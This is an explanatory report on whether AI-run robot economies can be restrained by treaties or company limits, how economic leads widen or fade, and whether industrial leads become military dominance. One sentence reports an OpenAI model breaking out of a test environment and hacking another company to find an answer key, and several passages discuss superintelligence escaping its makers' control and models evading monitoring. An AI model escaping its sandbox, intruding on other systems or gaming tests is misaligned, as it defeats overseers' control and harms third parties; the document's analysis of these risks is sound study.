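The teams in the model can be more careful, but they can't refuse to build. Binder expects government regulation to slow the spread of the robots but thinks that stopping it would be very hard, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to indefinitely keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder concludes that some country would allow the robots, because doing so would make it vastly richer within a few years.

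The argument is strongest for places within one country, since American states can't stop trade with each other. It is weaker for small countries because the robots need AI chips. On Binder's central estimate of the computing power AI needs, a million robot workers would require about 7,700 servers costing $3.3 billion. Many governments could afford that, but only if someone would sell them the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that the few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that make them are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. If both powers wanted to stop a third country, they could start by refusing to supply it with chips.

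Kokotajlo thinks China would slow down to some extent if the United States did, because Chinese progress relies largely on American work. He therefore suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This might gain a few years, but China could still choose to continue with what it already had.

### The argument that racing defeats its own purpose

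Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that these assumptions, which are behind the race to superintelligence, also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival might attack before the project was finished, and whoever controlled a successful project could threaten democracy at home.

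The risk of losing control of the AI matters most directly to the decision to hold back, because it threatens every country. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if it acted against its makers' wishes. Loss of control would also be more likely with such an AI, because it could give one state a decisive lead only by improving too quickly for others to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is, but Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not under current race conditions.

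Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. People often describe an arms race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs, where the first number in each pair is state A's. Their printed table has the 0s and 2s the other way round, which contradicts their explanation.

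| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state A believes that B will hold back with probability p, A expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better for A whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. So imperfect inspections would be enough if they showed that cheating was unlikely.

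This conclusion assumes that a state would gain little by racing alone. If that outcome were worth 9 instead of 2, state A would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that B would too. If it were worth more than 10, A would race even if it trusted B completely. A government that believed it could control superintelligence, and that its own rule would benefit the world, might value victory that highly. Leaders might also expect to gain personally from a race that was bad for their citizens.

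Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that would race despite the danger. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't, which would be equally bad, so building is the safer choice. The decision would reverse if inspections lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%, or if evidence such as a series of serious accidents raised the estimated risk of losing control above 20%. Kokotajlo describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key.

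The argument applies less well to a robot economy that grows without superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that gradual improvement would give rivals time to keep up, so no state would gain a decisive lead. A robot factory is also unlikely to escape its owner's control if the AI running it is no smarter than people. Without such a large shared danger, builders would find it harder to hold back when they could profit or feared falling behind.

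### Inspections and past treaties

Arms races waste money, yet treaties that limit them are rare. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without seeing so much that they learn military secrets. The problem is smallest when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian goods and isn't used in the rest of the economy.

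Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions, since it would probably need the largest data centres, which satellites can detect. They warn that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power. Robots meet neither condition, because the same factory could make tractors or military vehicles and every industry would use robots. An agreement would therefore have a better chance of limiting superintelligence than of limiting robots directly.

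The record of nuclear agreements is mixed. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia and the United States stopped carrying out the last one during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. These cases show that hostile states can accept inspections, but that their treaties can still fail over unrelated disputes.

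Kokotajlo sees one reason why AI might be easier to limit than nuclear weapons, which is that superintelligence might turn on its owner, while nuclear weapons are unlikely to. But superintelligence could also let its owners double their economy every year, an economic incentive that never existed with nuclear weapons.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for such an agreement. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

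Under the plan, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would then find existing chips using customer records and the huge power demand of large data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5%. All of these chips would go into data centres that the other side can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. The planners calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

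The two countries pause the training of new models while they negotiate. When training resumes, AI companies have to publish their research methods, but not the finished models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals adds to the danger, but the teams in that model have no agreement to enforce. Under Plan A, publishing methods would help each country check that the other was keeping its promises. AI then improves at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts. The countries hold it at that level while those AIs work on how to make superintelligence safe.

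Under Plan A, the physical economy keeps growing. Countries agree to let output double no more than once a year, and they enforce this by limiting and trading computing power. The world economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33. Over the 2030s, output rises about 200-fold, doubling every 16 months on average. This is about as fast as Binder expects a robot economy to grow with today's production methods. Plan A would therefore prevent the acceleration that Forethought expects, but not an industrial explosion.

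The limit on growth is meant to prevent another arms race. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. To avoid this, countries confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all sides can monitor. Other countries get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth if they follow the rules, which would weaken the temptation that Binder describes.

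If the agreement broke down, both sides would have many more chips than before and could race faster. The plan therefore has China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its own in Mongolia, where each could quickly seize the other's. The owner would destroy its chips rather than let them be captured. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that the planners prefer this to a complete halt because they think a halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something closer to a halt. It would also rely on America and China to track chips, but would ban dangerous research and restrict large training runs until AI development could continue safely.

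Plan A's biggest weakness is political. It assumes that the American government always chooses wisely, and it predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Semafor compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The planners put the chance that something like it will happen at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does. China's agreement may be easier to imagine, because China is losing the race in the scenario and would benefit from an enforced tie. A large American lead would make China more willing to agree, but it might make the American government less willing.

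### Limits proposed by AI companies

In late November 2026, the leaders of two American companies called for limits of their own. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that AI companies should agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks limits that can keep rising are not limits at all.

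To set a shared limit, builders would need to agree on how to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers often express it as perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

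Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults with this one. One is that loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples, which use Anthropic's internal ability score.

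| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies could also change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, or they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give AI unintended goals. He would also track the finished model's abilities, including how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

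Anthropic has made some commitments without waiting for its rivals. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's newest model. The company will also wait 14 days after finishing each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) explains that Amodei's essay also calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

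Many online commenters were hostile, and some accused both companies of trying to freeze the competition with Google, open-source developers and China. Their comments are weak evidence of the companies' motives, but it will be hard to persuade everyone else to accept a limit that suits the current leaders. Also, limits on AI models would slow a robot economy only by delaying the AI that runs it. Once a company had good enough AI, it could keep adding robots without training a better model.

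### Local resistance

Residents can also slow a build-out by opposing construction near them. Local opposition has already blocked or delayed data centres in several American states, where residents complain about electricity bills and water use.

A robot economy would give neighbours much more to object to, because data centres would be only a tiny part of it. They would also face new mines, smelters, power lines and factories, many of them running all night.

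Residents who oppose construction can act at once, because they don't need a treaty or a trustworthy rival. But they mostly push construction elsewhere, as Binder predicts for bans in single states. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* exist partly to avoid such obstacles, and governments could put them where few people live or where residents have little say. Local resistance could limit total construction only if it spread to most suitable places or became national law. It might still delay a country by months or years, which would matter a great deal if a rival's economy were doubling every year.

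### What would show that restraint can hold

A six-week delay is a small test. A company would provide much better evidence if it kept an expensive promise after a rival had overtaken it, for example by leaving a finished model unused for months while customers went elsewhere. Outside evaluators would have to confirm that it was not using the model in secret. If companies raised a limit whenever a new model approached it, that would support Downes' view.

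The US and Chinese governments could start by testing whether inspectors can find hidden AI chips. Each country could declare its chips and let the other's inspectors check a sample, while a neutral team hid a known number of chips to see how many the inspectors found. If they regularly missed a tenth, Plan A's figure of 98.5% would be far too optimistic, and a secret project could move much faster than Plan A predicts. Even if the trial succeeded, the agreement could still collapse in a crisis over Taiwan, as START did during the war in Ukraine.

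Restraint in building robots would be harder to demonstrate, because a country would need to have robots that could replace most workers and the money to build millions more, yet still keep to an agreed rate of growth. No country has yet been in that position.

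## Whether an economic lead would widen or fade

If no agreement holds countries back, one of them will probably build a robot economy first and, for a time, produce more than its rivals. The size and length of its lead would depend on how fast their economies grow and how quickly the others can copy the leader.

### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every T years, a head start of L years makes the leader 2^(L/T) times as large as an otherwise identical follower. The ratio stays the same because both keep doubling at the same pace. The table shows the ratio for different cases.

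| Head start | Doubling every year | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 years | 4 | 16 | 256 | 17 million |

The Earth's energy limits rule out the largest figure.

The formula assumes that both countries start with the same amount of industry. If the follower has four times as many factories to convert, a two-year head start with yearly doubling is only enough for the leader to match the follower's industry. This could matter a great deal if the United States led in AI, because China installs most of the world's new industrial robots.

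### Growth that speeds up

Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that a lead would widen if growth were superexponential. The note uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which larger economies have higher growth rates. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.05, the ratio of their outputs rises from 2 to 3 by t = 5.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
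|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The follower is always exactly ten years behind, so in year 10 it reaches an output of 2, the leader's starting output. But the leader grows faster every year, so ten years of growth makes a bigger and bigger difference. In practice the leader's growth would stop accelerating at some point. Once the follower reached the same maximum growth rate, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's would settle at 2^(L/T) again, where T is the shortest doubling time.

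Even without extremely fast growth, a constant lead in years could become a much larger lead in output. At 3% annual growth, a country with 50% more output than another is about 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually doubled every two years and the gap was still 14 years, the leader would be seven doublings ahead. Its economy would be 128 times as large and produce more than 99% of their combined output.

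This assumes that each country has to go through the same stages without trading with others or copying them. Davidson considers trade and copying, along with two other objections.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

Countries that trade can grow together as if they were one larger economy, so Forethought expects the biggest trading bloc, rather than the biggest country, to grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow without trading, the other countries, which produce the remaining three-quarters, could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

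A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. It could then refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so in theory it could insist on deals that preserved its lead.

Forethought thinks one country could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 70% of world output.

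The British example only weakly supports this. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, still far below half, and over those four centuries other countries had plenty of time to copy British machines. To pass 50%, the United States would have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world's. That would take 19 months if its output doubled every year while other economies did not grow. It would take longer if they were growing too, or if the first doubling took several years, as in Binder's model.

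An alliance could start closer to the threshold. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of the world's output, but they would lose that majority if any one of them left.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything a modern economy needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML and other essential steps carried out in several more countries. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of these chips.

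Forethought suggests that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It would regain its former output in 19 months if its economy doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. A gradual separation might slow its growth without shrinking its output.

However, this works only if a break hurts everyone about equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output. If a break cut its output by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, both sides would produce the same amount and the leader would lose its majority. The leader might well suffer more, because a few missing parts can stop a whole chip plant. Suppliers like ASML could also hold out for a large share of the profits, especially if they expected a second country to have equally good AI within a few months.

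### Copying

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to make each discovery, while other countries can learn from the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them. Forethought thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing how its performance improved with more computing. Customers can also train their own AI on the output of a better one, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

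A government that wanted to keep the robot economy from spreading abroad would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, which are mostly abroad. An American AI might direct German workers in an existing German factory to make better robots. If several American companies offered similar AI, the German factory owner might keep most of the profit. Whoever kept the profit, the robots would be in Germany, and the next generation of robots probably would be too.

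Forethought therefore expects a lot of technology to spread to other countries unless the leader makes a large, well-coordinated effort to stop it. The note leaves open whether American companies might buy up the foreign factories or instruct their AIs not to help anyone copy the new machines.

Copying helps a follower only if it is fast enough. If engineers need a year to take a robot apart and learn how to make it, a leader's economy that doubles every month will have doubled twelve times by the time they finish. Followers with good AI of their own could copy much faster than human engineers, so a lot depends on how far their AI is behind the leader's and whether the leader will sell them better AI.

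*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models diffusion as closing a fixed fraction δ of the gap in AI capability each month, in addition to the follower's own research. A simplified version, in which the follower does no research, shows what this implies. The gap stops growing once diffusion closes as much of it each month as the leader adds. If δ is 5%, this happens when the follower is

1 / 0.05 = 20 months

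behind, however fast the leader is moving.

If the follower's output lagged by 20 months, the leader would produce about three times as much if both economies doubled every year, and about 100 times as much if both doubled every three months. So if technology spreads at a fixed pace, the lead in months is limited, but faster growth still increases the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's. To keep that ratio the same, copying would have to speed up as much as growth did.

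### The danger of setting a precedent

A bloc might also hold back because its members fear that some of them would later outgrow the others. Forethought gives the example of 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that no bloc forms in the first place.

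Davidson doubts that this would restrain a single country, because its government could stop regions from breaking away. Members of a bloc might also trust each other because they shared an ideology such as democracy, or because AI made their promises enforceable.

America's allies would have more reason to worry. The United States produces nearly half of the alliance's combined output, so after they helped it outgrow the rest of the world, it could soon stop needing them too.

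### Resources in space

Even a country that outgrew everyone else might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology and ran out of new resources, it would stop growing, and the others would eventually catch up.

Forethought suggests that the leading country could stay ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous and lasting advantage.

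It is unclear whether the leader could claim a larger share of the solar system than its share of world output. A country with 60% of output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, particularly if its rivals realised that letting it take everything would leave them powerless. Davidson thinks a first mover might do better than that, but doesn't try to settle the question.

Even if countries divided the resources of space in proportion to their economic output, a lead could become permanent. A country that had 90% of world output when it expanded into space could claim 90% of the sun's energy and keep it after the others had caught up in technology.

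Space does little to explain how a country would get that far ahead. An economy that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth would need about 30 more doublings to use the sun's entire output. A country that arrived first would also need to keep later arrivals away, which is partly a military question.

### RAND's model

Davidson explains how a lead could widen but doesn't estimate how often it would. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates thousands of cases in which a lead can either widen or fade. The title is RAND's term for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't catch up.

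The model tracks the gaps between two economies. It measures them in logarithms, so a gap of 0 means that the two are equal and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gap in technology is x, the gap in how widely each economy uses AI is z, the gap in hardware such as chips and data centres is h, and the gap in income is y. They change over time as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

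dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

In the first equation, the technology gap widens as the leader learns from using more AI, but the leader can learn only from as much AI as its hardware can run. In the second, better technology increases the use of AI, while a shortage of hardware limits it. In the third, the leader buys more hardware as its economy gets richer. The leader also begins with advantages φ, ξ and ψ, which fade after 3 to 24 months.

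The three λ terms describe how each gap would change on its own. A negative λ makes the gap shrink as the follower copies the leader. With λx at −0.14, for example, half the technology gap would disappear in five years. A positive λx makes the technology gap grow faster as it gets larger, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. Sytsma uses a positive λx to represent an intelligence explosion.

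Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether the technology gap shrinks or grows on its own | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the use of AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
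| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits the use of AI | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary advantages | 0 to 1 |

The temporary advantages can be very large. At the top of the range, two years would put the leader about seven times ahead in technology, AI use or hardware before any feedback took effect.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of them and slowly in the other half. The lead faded in about 20% of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded and how long the temporary advantage lasted. The other runs counted as diverging, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

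A longer temporary advantage hardly changed how often leads faded, but it made the leads that widened grow larger. The gap reached a hundredfold in 39% to 46% of the runs with a three-month advantage, and in 58% to 62% with a two-year advantage.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. In nearly all the others, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used the hardware to run more AI, and learned from using that AI. This loop can widen a lead even if technology spreads to the follower. Sytsma adds in a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that a follower can close the gap in AI models, as DeepSeek did, without closing the gaps in use or infrastructure.

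### Why the shares are not probabilities

The results depend heavily on the range chosen for λx, and most runs diverge because of that choice. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing in 62.5% of draws. In this model, a lead always widens eventually when technology is self-reinforcing.

The top of that range is a rough estimate. It assumes that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite rivals copying it.

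The published counts let readers try other assumptions. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82, or about 5%, did. The table combines these two rates to show the chance of a hundredfold gap for different probabilities that technological progress is self-reinforcing.

| Chance of self-reinforcing progress | Share of runs with a hundredfold gap |
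|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

All the other ranges are unchanged in these figures, and several of those are guesses too. For instance, nobody has measured how much a country's AI improves because its economy uses more of it, so Sytsma lets that effect vary from zero to very strong.

The model also leaves out trade in goods between the two economies and the tendency for copying to get easier as the gap widens, two of the forces that Davidson considers most important. Sytsma notes that trade could either widen or narrow the gap. If larger gaps led to faster catch-up, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would end in a very large but limited gap.

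### Denying the leader what it needs

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. The most effective policy was to restrict the leader's access to advanced computing and to the supplies it needs for expansion. The table shows how often this prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years, in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

| Strength of the policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
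|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

With an intelligence explosion, even the strong policy usually only delayed the result by about a year. The restrictions slowed the leader's AI use and hardware purchases, but its technology kept improving itself. Acting earlier helped somewhat, and the strong policy then worked about a quarter of the time.

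Without an intelligence explosion, late action worked well because it broke the loop between income, hardware and learning. But the 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs, and it assumes that a much poorer follower can still cut the leader off, which would be possible only if the leader depended on the follower for something essential. China might be able to withhold robot parts, but most countries have nothing comparable.

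A gentler policy used technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries. Even the strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in less than 1% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and in 19% of the runs without one.

### The record of catch-up growth

Many technological leads have faded. In the 20th century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. *A Herding-Based Model of Technological Transfer and Economic Convergence* (Gontis and Kolinets, 2026) explains growth in Central and Eastern Europe similarly. In its model, people adopt a technology partly for their own benefit and partly because others around them have adopted it, so adoption can speed up as it spreads.

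Bans on exporting knowledge have failed before. Britain forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left for America in 1789. Within a year he had developed the country's first viable cotton-spinning mill. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) uses this case to explain why experience matters most when production is complicated. Americans who had never built a mill struggled to compete with Slater, so Rhode Island temporarily pulled ahead of other states.

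Slater's move shows that one person's knowledge can be enough to start an industry. A leader whose AIs did most of the research would have fewer people who could take its knowledge to a rival. Rivals might still be able to steal the AI itself, which would give them far more than one expert's knowledge.

Other gaps have widened for centuries. In 1800 output per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's, and now it is about a 25th. Low wages could also delay the spread of robots to poor countries. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks at American wages. If it replaced workers who earned $2,000 a year, that would take more than three years, even if the robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people.

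Rich countries without leading AI companies could also fall behind. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that Japan and South Korea could shelter their industries and then return to world markets because they were growing faster than everyone else. By contrast, today's middle-sized powers have ageing populations and would have to catch up with economies that were accelerating. Leicht also expects companies close behind the leaders to struggle as the computing power for new models becomes more expensive.

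The historical record is good evidence that economic leads fade over decades, but it provides little evidence about leads measured in months. Even in China, the most striking case of catch-up growth, output per person is still only about a third of America's after more than 40 years. If a robot economy doubled every year, a follower that needed even five years to copy it would end up 32 times smaller.

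### Export controls

The United States already restricts other countries' access to AI models and the chips that run them. According to Leicht, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations in 2026, none of them foreign companies or governments. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start in using the most capable AI. The Trump administration's later use of its export-control powers effectively cut off global access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

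A two-month head start would give the leader about 12% more output than a rival if both economies doubled every year, and four times as much if they doubled every month. Delays that seem minor now could become decisive if growth accelerated as Davidson expects.

American controls on advanced chips have been leaky. They restricted sales to China, but Chinese companies could still use the chips remotely, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to close this loophole. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large numbers of restricted chips abroad, and those with existing arrangements have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

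The same article cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, and that the new rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. The disruption to cloud business is the kind of cost that Forethought expects a leader to face, and the American government has so far accepted that cost.

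Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for America and its allies to extend these controls. The case is strongest if one country develops superintelligence well before the others, because the controls would then delay the followers' AI when each month mattered most. It is weaker if, as Binder argues, human-level AI is enough to run a robot economy, because a follower could then get by with older models and fewer chips.

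China could lack the chips to train the best AI and still have enough to run its first robots. If one of Binder's servers draws about 10 kilowatts, including cooling, the 1.5 gigawatts of chips that have already reached China would be equivalent to 150,000 servers. On his central estimate of the computing power AI needs, these could do the work of nearly 20 million people, almost twice the ten million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030.

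## Whether an industrial lead would become military dominance

A country whose robot economy produced several times as much as its rivals' could build several times as many weapons. It would probably become the strongest military power, but it would need much more to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and even a poor country can deter a rich one if some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The leader would have to overcome those weapons to dominate the world, and its rivals would have to give it enough time to try.

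### From factories to armed forces

War planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder draws on this history to argue that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. It would need no defence workers, and fewer and fewer soldiers to use the weapons. A state with a small population and an autonomous industrial base could then have far more firepower than a much more populous state without one.

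Binder assumes no new technology, so his argument is about quantity. In *AI 2027*, better weapons come before greater numbers. The robot army of May 2028 is much smaller than human armies but far more advanced, and the Pentagon gets first claim on new robots. AI designs new drones, missiles and missile interceptors, and wins every war game as a strategist. It also takes over intelligence analysis, which now occupies close to a million people in the United States. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to study each piece of data more closely than people can, at a fraction of the cost.

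A large economy can't always increase weapons production quickly. Together, the American and European economies are many times the size of Russia's, but during the war in Ukraine their output of artillery shells rose by only about 70% a year. A robot economy should do better, because it would consist largely of the machinery, metal and construction industries that arms production needs.

Spending on weapons also slows growth, because a missile can't help build another factory. Suppose two equal economies could each double every year if they reinvested their whole surplus. One spends half of its surplus on arms, so it doubles every two years. After four years, it has grown to four times its original size and has arms worth three times its original capital. The other has bought no arms and has grown to 16 times its original size. If it could switch its whole surplus to weapons, it would match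 its rival's arsenal in about four months. A leader would therefore do best to arm late, as long as nobody attacked it before then.

### Numbers and adaptation

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers matter in battle. If every weapon can find and aim at the enemy's weapons, a side's fighting strength is

S = q × N²

where N is the number of weapons and q is the effectiveness of each. A side with four times as many weapons can therefore match an enemy whose weapons are 16 times as effective. RAND researchers used a model from that period to compare a force of expensive drones with 950 cheaper, simpler ones, and the cheap drones won, according to ScienceBlog.

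If the two sides can't see each other and have to fire into an area where the enemy might be, strength is instead q × N, and having four times as many weapons is only a fourfold advantage. Hiding therefore helps the smaller side, and AI could improve decoys as well as sensors. A RAND report by Burdette (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the American military to use AI for deception as well as for large numbers of weapons.

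The war in Ukraine shows how far a smaller country can resist a larger one. Before the 2022 invasion, Russia had about nine times Ukraine's economic output and more than three times its population. Ukraine still kept most of its territory, with the help of a great deal of Western money and weapons. Cheap drones helped it hold the front when it was short of shells and soldiers. Its sea drones and missiles drove Russian warships out of much of the western Black Sea, even though it had almost no navy left.

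But drones did not bring either side a quick victory. When each side learned to jam the other's radio signals, both began using drones that trail an optical fibre, which can't be jammed. Soldiers hung nets over roads to catch drones. New designs often lost much of their advantage within months, so an army could not rely on making millions of the same drone.

A superintelligence could redesign weapons much faster than either army did in Ukraine, and a robot economy could retool its factories to make them. However, the weaker side can often respond with something as simple as a net to stop drones. The war in Ukraine is also an imperfect comparison because neither side was years ahead in technology.

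Defeating an army does not guarantee control of a country either. In a late 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, pointed out that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies. Robot soldiers might have let it fight longer, because fewer Americans would have died, but they would not have made the governments it supported more popular.

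### Nuclear deterrence

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Countries protect these weapons by putting them in submarines, in hardened silos or on trucks that keep moving. An enemy that can't destroy nearly all of them has strong reasons not to attack.

Winter-Levy argues that, between nuclear powers, the outcome of a dispute depends less on wealth or the number of weapons than on which side cares more and will take greater risks. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia over its vital interests. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output and still can't make it do what they want. If output doubled every year, a leader would need a ten-year head start to gain a 1,000-fold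 lead over an otherwise equal rival.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat even those weapons and decide its rivals' fate. More factories could plausibly give a state subnuclear dominance, but a strategic monopoly would require a way to stop rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons after an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI could provide one.

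### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, block the orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. It could also combine these methods. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI would make any of them reliable.

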